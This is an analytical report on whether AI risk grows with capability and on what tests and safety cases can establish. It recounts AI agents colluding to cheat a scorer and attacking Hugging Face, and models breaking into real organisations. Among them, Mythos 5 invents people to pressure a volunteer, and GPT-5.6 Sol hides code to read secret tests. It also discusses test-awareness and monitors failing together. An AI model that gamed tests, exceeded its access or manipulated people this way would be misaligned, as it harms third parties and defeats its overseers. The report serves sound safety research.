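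The critics of the reasoning want different things done. LeCun would regulate products but not research, while Marcus wants a public agency with real authority over developers. Garfinkel supports more work on safety and better arguments for it. Thorstad concludes that reducing the risk of extinction deserves money and attention alongside problems such as poverty and disease, but not absolute priority over them.

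People disagree much more about restricting AI than about reviewing it. In a survey published in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split over whether regulators should draw red lines, but broadly supported making companies more transparent. Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI Futures Project also agree on transparency, outside audits, and enough government expertise to notice an intelligence explosion that a company tried to keep secret.

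## Does danger rise as systems become more capable?

Graded scrutiny assumes that more capable systems are more dangerous. The evidence for this differs between misuse and misalignment. Researchers study misuse by asking models, or people using them, to attempt something difficult and counting the successes. Much of the evidence on misalignment comes from accidents. In July 2026, three organisations discovered serious ones in their own tests.

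### Simulated cyberattacks

In computer security, AI systems' ability to do harm has clearly risen. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI gives the model access to the network and tells it to attack, so the exercise measures the model's capability but not its propensity to attack unprompted.

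Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps of a simulated network attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and offered only to selected organisations, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level exercises in single skills. No model could solve any of these exercises before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed the attack on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done.

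AISI also estimates the length, in human working time, of the longest tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, but AISI can't tell by how much because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

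These results show what models can do to an easy target. The simulated network had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker started inside it. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business systems once somebody has given it access, and that its tests can't show whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

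### A laboratory trial with novices

A high score on a biology test may not mean that a model is dangerous. AISI found that frontier models far surpass people with doctorates or similar experience at answering biology questions. But making a biological weapon also takes practical skill, and someone who knows the steps can still fail to carry them out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners do practical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups and followed them through eight weeks of sessions in summer 2025. One group could use leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the other had only the internet. After learning to use a pipette, participants tried to grow mammalian cells, copy genetic material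 and produce a virus. Together, these tasks resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence.

Hong and colleagues found that 5.2 percent of the people with AI completed the sequence (about four people), compared with 6.6 percent of those without it (about five). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four.

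The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with the model}}{\text{performance without it}}$$

Here the ratio is about 0.8, but with so few successes, a rough calculation gives a 95 percent range from about 0.2 to 3. A fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of an effect safety studies should be able to detect, looks unlikely, but a doubling remains possible. They warn against reading "no significant difference" as proof of safety for this reason, and because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm.

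One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), also reported signs that AI helped with individual steps. Small improvements at each step can have a large combined effect. If a beginner has a 40 percent chance of completing each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is 6.4 percent. Raising each chance to 50 percent nearly doubles the overall chance, to 12.5 percent. But by the same arithmetic, one step that AI can't help with keeps the overall chance low.

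A second study, of biology tasks done on a computer, had a very different result. According to Scale Labs, which ran it with the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, beginners with AI consistently outperformed those with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several tests. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to test fears about AI and biology experimentally. The simplest explanation for the difference is that models in 2025 were good at supplying knowledge and reasoning but did little to improve manual skill.

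The effect in the laboratory was smaller than many experts had predicted, but the models tested were from mid-2025 and later ones are far more capable. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the result a baseline for future trials. One trial can't show whether danger rises with capability, so the same experiment would have to be repeated with a stronger model. A repeat should perhaps include trained biologists too, since they need much less help than beginners and may be the first people a model could enable to make a weapon.

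### Marginal risk and the gains to defenders

The trial's second group has internet access but no AI, so the trial tests for marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could do anyway. Vaccaro and colleagues would also run the AI alone on the same tasks, to see whether the person contributes anything or just passes on the model's answer.

A ratio can mislead if it appears without the underlying chances. An attacker whose chance of success rises from one in a million to five in a million gets the same fivefold uplift as one whose chance rises from 10 to 50 percent, but the second increase matters far more. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning sign that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That is sensible, although even a tiny rise from zero would produce an infinite ratio.

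People also disagree about what the comparison should include. Suppose existing tools give an attacker a 1 percent chance of success and one company's model raises it to 3 percent. A rival then releases an equally capable model. Each company can now correctly say that its own model has a marginal risk of zero, because attackers could use the other one, even though the two models together have tripled the attacker's chances. Anthropic's decision in 2023 to leave rival models out of its baseline avoids this problem, but a company that does this may hold back a model even when attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

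In computer security, such help becomes freely available fairly soon. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the leading closed models with models whose weights anyone can download. The best open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, refused a few tasks, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again.

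Greater capability also helps defenders, because repairing a weakness and exploiting it both start with finding it. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used frontier models to look for faults in its own cloud systems. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for a similar purpose, giving technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The gap of 4 to 7 months is roughly how long such a head start might last.

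The danger from a new cyber capability could therefore rise and then fall, peaking after attackers obtain the capability but before defenders have finished using it. Organisations that rarely update their software would gain little from defenders' head start. Defence is also harder in biology, where vaccines take much longer to distribute than software updates. So capability raises the harm an attacker could do, but how much harm follows depends on access to the model and the state of people's defences.

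### Why misalignment could become more dangerous

Defenders can't rely on a head start if the attacker is the developer's own model. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, gives three reasons to expect this risk to grow. One is that a model that can do more reasoning out of sight is more likely to end up deceiving its developers and working against them unnoticed. Another is that Redwood expects future abilities to come increasingly from training on long tasks, which it thinks makes misalignment more likely.

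Danger also rises because people give more capable systems more to do. If a model is useful enough, its owners will give it access, run many copies and check less of its work, whereas nobody lets a weak model run a company's computers unsupervised because it would do the job badly. Finally, serious harm takes ability to cause. Current models might fail to sabotage research without detection, or to escape the developer's control and then outcompete humanity, even if they tried.

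These reasons reinforce one another. If the chance that a model is misaligned, the number of opportunities it has and its chance of success at each one all double, the expected harm rises about eightfold. Redwood's essay gives rough guesses of the risk for companies that take no special precautions against hidden misalignment. AI that made AI research three times as fast would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of AI taking over the world. The equivalent chance is about 5 percent for AI that made the research ten times as fast, and 25 percent for AI that could only just automate it completely. These are one author's guesses, described in the essay as very uncertain, and they would be a poor basis for a precise limit. But they illustrate the argument that most of the danger arrives late and quickly.

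The weakest part of the argument that danger rises with capability is the claim that more capable models are more likely to be misaligned. Better models understand instructions better, and developers have improved their training methods. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. But Anthropic also said the model probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any it had released before. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a beginner but leads climbers to more dangerous places.

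Both statements can be true. Suppose an old model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, and its better-behaved successor does so once in 50,000. If the company gives the successor twenty times as many tasks, harmful actions will quadruple, and each may do more damage because the successor has wider access. Such heavy use is realistic, since Anthropic said in its risk report on Mythos Preview that its own staff relied on the model a great deal for coding, generating data and other work.

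### The incidents discovered in July 2026

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood found in about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. Around 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common motive for the attack, according to their recorded reasoning, was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR and Redwood found that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

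*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Much of the effort was pointless because many of the agents already had the answers they needed. After reading about the test online, they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject those answers.

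OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5, a later relative of Mythos Preview, published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems before the site removed it. An internal research model searched about 9,000 targets for openings and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

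On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models and records 19 actions outside the limits of the test. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, and nearly all came from one model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
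| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI said that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow, and that the outcome depended more on alert people than on technical barriers.

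Together, these cases support two of Redwood's reasons. The models had access that their developers would not have thought risky with weaker models, and they had the skill to use it. AISI says it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. The cases are less clear evidence that more capable models are more likely to be misaligned, since nobody has searched the records of weaker models as carefully. AISI is now auditing its past tests for behaviour it may have missed.

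### How much did the tests themselves cause?

Several of these incidents began with human mistakes. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, and neither Anthropic nor its contractor realised this. The models therefore had some reason to think that the companies they found were part of the exercise. In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the model to believe that it could not complete the task without breaking the rules.

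But mistakes explain only part of what happened. Opus 4.7 eventually identified its target as real in all four runs, but never stopped for that reason. Some of AISI's runs went wrong even with correct instructions. By September, Anthropic had found two recurring alignment problems across its own incidents, including one it called biased reasoning.

To address the excuse more directly, AISI later gave Mythos 5 a summary of the task so far and added that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out, or convinced itself that the target was simulated. AISI saw such self-serving reasoning more often in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models.

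That comparison supports the idea that misalignment grows with ability, but other comparisons don't. The internal research model was the newest of the three models in Anthropic's review, and the only one that stopped when it realised its target was real. This is a single case, though, and the model had already broken into the target before it stopped.

A better comparison is between two models that OpenAI describes as similar in scale, GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood think Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. That share depends partly on how many agents ran each model, so it doesn't prove that the internal model was twenty times worse. OpenAI says cheating became more common during one of the internal model's training runs and the training rewarded it, a cause that has little to do with ability.

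*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports a similar contrast. Anthropic restarted the AISI incident many times from the same point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Because the situation had already gone wrong by that point, the 83 percent figure would be a very poor estimate of how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary use. It is more informative as a comparison between models in the same situation.

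Even copies of similar models behaved differently. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and did not take part. One agent hesitated to harm a real company's systems, then proceeded when another agent told it to. Their abilities could hardly have differed much, so the situation must have caused the difference in behavior.

Safeguards matter at least as much. OpenAI had run the test without the protections on its public products. It later added the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, which could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

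These are the companies' own claims, and METR and Redwood did not examine the safeguards or check OpenAI's report. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack, so the monitors might do less well against an unfamiliar problem. The protections also work only if they are switched on. Both companies have since tightened their controls on testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's account explain, but people who download an open model can run it without any such controls.

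AISI reports no clear sign of similar attacks outside tests, but there has been milder misbehaviour. Anthropic (2026) describes an unstaged case in which a volunteer on a software project rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### What capability can and can't predict

Capability is a better guide to the worst a system could do than to what it will do. A very low score on a capability test is reassuring if the testers have tried hard enough, because a model that can't break into a network won't do so for a criminal or on its own initiative. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because a model that almost never misbehaves and runs behind strong safeguards can score as highly as the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Developers can use a capability threshold to decide when to look more closely, but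 a threshold based on ability alone would probably have put that model and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same class.

To assess the danger from misuse, evaluators still need to measure how much a model helps attackers, how many attackers can get the model, and how quickly defenders can fix the weaknesses it finds. The laboratory trial measured how much a model helped one kind of attacker.

Tests for misalignment need to measure models' propensity to misbehave, and the incidents suggest that these tests should include nearly impossible tasks and groups of agents. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. AISI also suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. A test with only solvable problems would miss this behaviour,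 and a test that studied each agent alone would miss much of the trouble at OpenAI, which spread from agent to agent.

Persistence makes capability and danger hard to separate. A model that keeps trying after many failures will complete longer tasks, and developers value it for that. The same persistence kept OpenAI's agents working for days on a problem they should have abandoned. Unless a model also learns when to stop, training it to be more capable may make it more dangerous in this way.

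Some dangerous behaviour will show up only when a model is in use. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before giving the model to more of its staff, but the most worrying behaviour emerged later, while Anthropic was monitoring the model at work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before release remain necessary but can't be the main means of control, and that developers should extend access in stages and keep assessing the model as they do.

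Accidents are another source of measurements if somebody investigates them properly. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish what safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It also wants them to trace the behaviour to the training that produced it. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with the resulting outage in early July did not understand what it meant, and the tests resumed.

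## How much evidence does a more dangerous system need, and can tests supply it?

Anthropic's review found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 test runs. With only 1,000 runs, the company would have had a 96 percent chance of finding none. Whether 1,000 clean runs are enough depends on how much damage a single failure could do and how often people will use the system.

### Severity and the number of trials

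Suppose a system has the same small chance $p$ of failing disastrously on every task, and that one task has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through $n$ test tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

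The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. If the true rate were above $3/n$, testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Drug regulators use the same rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody suffered in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. With small samples, that limit stays high. Five of the models in AISI's incident report stayed within the limits of the test in a combined 44 runs, but the upper bound on their rate of misbehaviour is still nearly 7 percent.

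The rule also gives the number of trials a developer needs. If people give the system $N$ tasks a year and will accept one disaster every $T$ years, the allowed failure rate is $1/(NT)$, and so

$$n = 3NT$$

Suppose a system does 10 million tasks a year and could cause a disaster that people would accept at most once a century. It will do a billion tasks in a century, so the allowed rate is one in a billion, and the developer needs about 3 billion trials without a disaster, or 300 years of normal use. If the worst failure were 1,000 times milder and people accepted it 1,000 times as often, or ten times a year, the allowed rate would be one in a million. The developer would then need about 3 million trials, which is less than four months of normal use.

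The average harm per year is the same in both cases, so the example assumes that a thousand small accidents are as bad as one accident a thousand times larger. Most people would want a stricter limit for harm that nobody could recover from. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators tolerate only very low probabilities of the worst outcomes. It cites the table that aviation authorities use, in which the acceptable likelihood of an event falls as its severity rises.

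A large AI company could afford 3 billion trials at one cent each, which would cost $30 million. But a trial has to resemble the situation in which the disaster might happen, and such situations can be long and expensive to reproduce. One full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 3 billion attempts would cost $255 billion.

A developer can also reduce the number of trials it needs by limiting use, at least while it keeps control of the model. If only a few vetted organisations had the system and together gave it 10,000 tasks a year, one disaster a century would mean one per million tasks, and 3 million trials would again be enough.

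All of this assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use, and that somebody would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Anthropic's six bad runs passed as clean until the company went back through its records. Misuse causes a different problem, because attackers search for the one request in a billion that works, rather than sending requests at random, and share it when they find it.

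### What software engineers had already found

Engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models existed. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that this requirement is reasonable, since it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they argued that nobody could show by testing that complex software met it.

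They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Somebody who starts out confident in the program will need less testing, but then most of their final confidence comes from that initial belief, which needs evidence of its own.

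Finding and repairing faults helps, but with diminishing returns. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose 3.7-fold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers find the common faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't assume the old version's clean record applies to the new one.

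A company's good track record adds less evidence than one might expect. If its last $n$ products all met the standard, and nobody knows anything else about its methods, the chance that the next one will meet it is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and a frontier model may not.

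Faster computers have since made it practical to run far more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, but they thought that with enough trials, the main uncertainty is whether the simulation is accurate and whether the automatic checker can recognise a failure. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what can be shown. The limit depends on the system, and some designs are much easier to test than others.

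### From counting trials to making a case

A developer can show that a chatbot can't switch off a power station by showing that the two aren't connected, without running 3 billion trials. Reviewers of very dangerous systems therefore tend to ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies.

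Clymer and colleagues propose building a safety case for AI in six steps. The developer first describes the system and its setting, including human reviewers and monitoring software. It then turns the claim that nothing terrible will happen into specific claims, such as that the model's weights will not leave the company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers will obey the terms of service. It then divides the system into parts, shows that none of them is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and considers whether they could cause one together.

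The developer's central argument changes as the system becomes more capable. At first the developer can argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe, even without restrictions. Northgate, the hypothetical company in the first section, could say this about its older model, which did worse than unaided people on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

To make such an argument, a team has to work out how a criminal or the model itself might cause the harm, and then design safe tasks that anyone following those routes would have to be able to do. The model must fail at these tasks even after the developer has trained it on examples of people doing them. The developer also needs evidence that this training would have revealed the ability if it existed, that the model will not acquire the ability while in use, and that the team is about as good at thinking of attacks as real attackers would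 be. All of this is easier if the model fails even at much simpler versions of the dangerous task, because a few mistakes in the testing then matter less.

Northgate's new model did better than those people, so the company has to make a control argument, which is an argument that its safeguards prevent the harm. The evidence comes from people who try to defeat the safeguards, on the pessimistic assumption that some users, and perhaps the model too, will try as hard as they can to cause a catastrophe. The developer must also keep the weights secure, because a thief could run the model without safeguards. If one AI system monitors another, the developer also needs a reason to trust the monitor.

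Control arguments apply only where the safeguards are running. A sound safety case for OpenAI's public products would not have covered the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because that test ran without the products' protections. Control also becomes harder as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that very capable systems will do work that people can't easily check, and may find ways around the safeguards that no human tester would think of.

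At that point the developer has to argue that the system can be trusted not to cause harm, even though it could. This requires evidence that the system behaves well in a wide range of situations and a reason to expect the same in new ones. The hardest possibility to exclude is that the model behaves well only because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Clymer and colleagues think that strong arguments for trust will probably require fundamental advances in research. For still more powerful systems, they suggest that people might have to rely on AI advisers that had already earned their trust.

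*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that methods for showing inability are fairly well established, but that developers don't yet have established methods for the later arguments and haven't tested them in the real world. They will need those arguments when a mistake would do the most damage.

### Backup systems and shared mistakes

Engineers commonly get very low failure rates from imperfect parts by adding backups. Suppose an AI agent works under two monitors, and a disaster requires all three to fail on the same task. If each fails once in 1,000 tasks and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together once in a billion tasks. To support the one-in-1,000 figure, a developer needs only about 3,000 trials of each without a failure, or 9,000 in total, instead of the 3 billion needed to test the combined system directly.

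However, the failures are probably related. Suppose one task in 500 is unusually difficult, and the agent and both monitors each fail on half of those tasks and on no others. Each still fails once in 1,000 tasks, but all three fail together once in 4,000, which is 250,000 times the rate in the first calculation.

The same problem appeared on a smaller scale in experiments with conventional software. When separate teams wrote programs for the same job, using the programs together improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone. Training on similar data makes AI systems even more likely to share weaknesses, and a capable agent might also look for an argument that persuades both monitors. Clymer and colleagues suggest training the monitors on different data and measuring whether they still make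 the same mistakes.

Releasing a model in stages helps with unrelated failures, because the developer can see the failure rate rise before several failures are likely to happen at once. It helps much less if many copies of a model behave well and then all misbehave at the same time.

### Can a safety case mislead?

A safety case can be wrong even if its calculation is convincing. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period in which a system is used. Suppose a developer calculates a risk far below that, but there is a 5 percent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the risk is 10 percent if it does. The overall risk is then at least 0.5 percent, five times the limit. Once the calculated risk is low enough, the overall risk depends mainly on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how high the risk would be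 if it were. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) addresses this problem with Assurance 2.0, a method for judging how much confidence to place in a safety case, and applies it to the claim that a model is unable to help with serious cyberattacks.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the field of safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method's substance. They complain that most safety cases for AI concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They think a safety case for AI should start before training and cover choices such as which data to leave out and whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. It should remain in use until the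 developer retires the system.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision somebody has already made. One AI safety researcher they cite goes further, arguing that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is for collecting evidence about risks. That describes the method fairly, but it doesn't remove the temptation for a company to look mainly for evidence that supports a release.

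An inquiry into the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod, raised a similar concern and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would keep both, with the developer arguing that the system is safe and outside experts arguing that it is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. It seems worth paying somebody other than the developer to look for flaws in the argument, whatever the document is called.

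### Abilities that testers fail to find

Any argument that a model can't do something depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out its full ability. In 2024, researchers tested whether GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could exploit a common type of software flaw called a buffer overflow. It succeeded in 5 percent of cases. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and its success rate rose to 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). Anyone relying on the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

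Newer models may need less help of this kind, since developers now train them to use tools and work through long tasks. Barnett and Thiergart consider this possible but very uncertain. Testers can also train a model on examples of the dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability by performing badly on purpose. But they can only do this if people already know how to perform the task, so it doesn't work for types of attack that no human has discovered.

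A test can also become too easy. In the exam formula from the first section, with $a = 1$, a model whose capability is five units above the difficulty of the hardest task succeeds at it 99.3 percent of the time, and a model six units above succeeds 99.8 percent of the time. On 100 such tasks, both would average less than one mistake, so testers could hardly tell them apart. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models reach this point. AISI's cyber tests were nearly saturated by the spring of 2026.

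### METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, expresses a model's ability in human working time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. It then estimates the length of task that the model completes half of the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

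Estimates of a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, become unreliable near the length of the longest test tasks. If a model completes most of the day-long tasks, testers have no harder ones that it would fail half the time, so they have to extrapolate. In May 2026 METR said its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above about 16 hours.

A month later, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate answers that revealed the secret tests METR would use to check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored these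 attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The first probably understates the model's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. The last counts tasks as solved when Sol cheated on them. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which explains the very wide interval.

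Which figure is most useful depends on the question. If Sol gets an answer by exploiting a hidden weakness in a test, that answer is little evidence that it could do weeks of AI research. But the ability to find and exploit such a weakness is part of what someone worried about hacking wants to measure.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, that Sol would not allow AI research to run without people, and that it did not reach OpenAI's highest capability threshold for AI self-improvement. The evidence for this inability argument was mostly indirect. METR relied on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but a trend is weak evidence about a model that departs from it, and such a model would be the most important to catch. OpenAI also had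 to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Tests that don't resemble real use

Some models can tell that they are being tested, and METR saw substantial signs of this in Sol. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Suppose the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Then 3 billion clean trials provide no more evidence than 300 million trials it didn't recognise, and if it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough.

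In several of the July incidents, models seem to have behaved worse because they believed, or persuaded themselves, that their targets were simulated. Testers therefore can't assume that recognizing a test makes a model look safer than it is.

METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see. OpenAI had noticed incidents in its own use of the model and reported them to METR, which suggested that it might also detect more serious problems, such as systematic power-seeking. METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. An outside tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether such a model had improved or was hiding its faults. The attack on Hugging Face in July weakens this limited reassurance, because agents that seldom tried to deceive anyone still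 broke into the company before OpenAI stopped them.

Real tasks can also run much longer than tests. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of taking a harmful action at each step, a 20-step test will reveal the problem about 0.2 percent of the time. In a 5,000-step job, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 39 percent. As an example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new long-running model inside the company saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused their access.

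OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had seen. It says that a useful test should match real use in both the kind and the length of its tasks, and that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in practice. This is the company's own account, but it is good evidence that an imperfect set of tests can improve. However, each new test came too late to prevent the failure it was based on.

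### What can tests establish?

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that better tests will not solve the main problem, which is that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. When a model fails a dangerous task, testers know only that they did not get it to succeed, and it may still be capable of the task.

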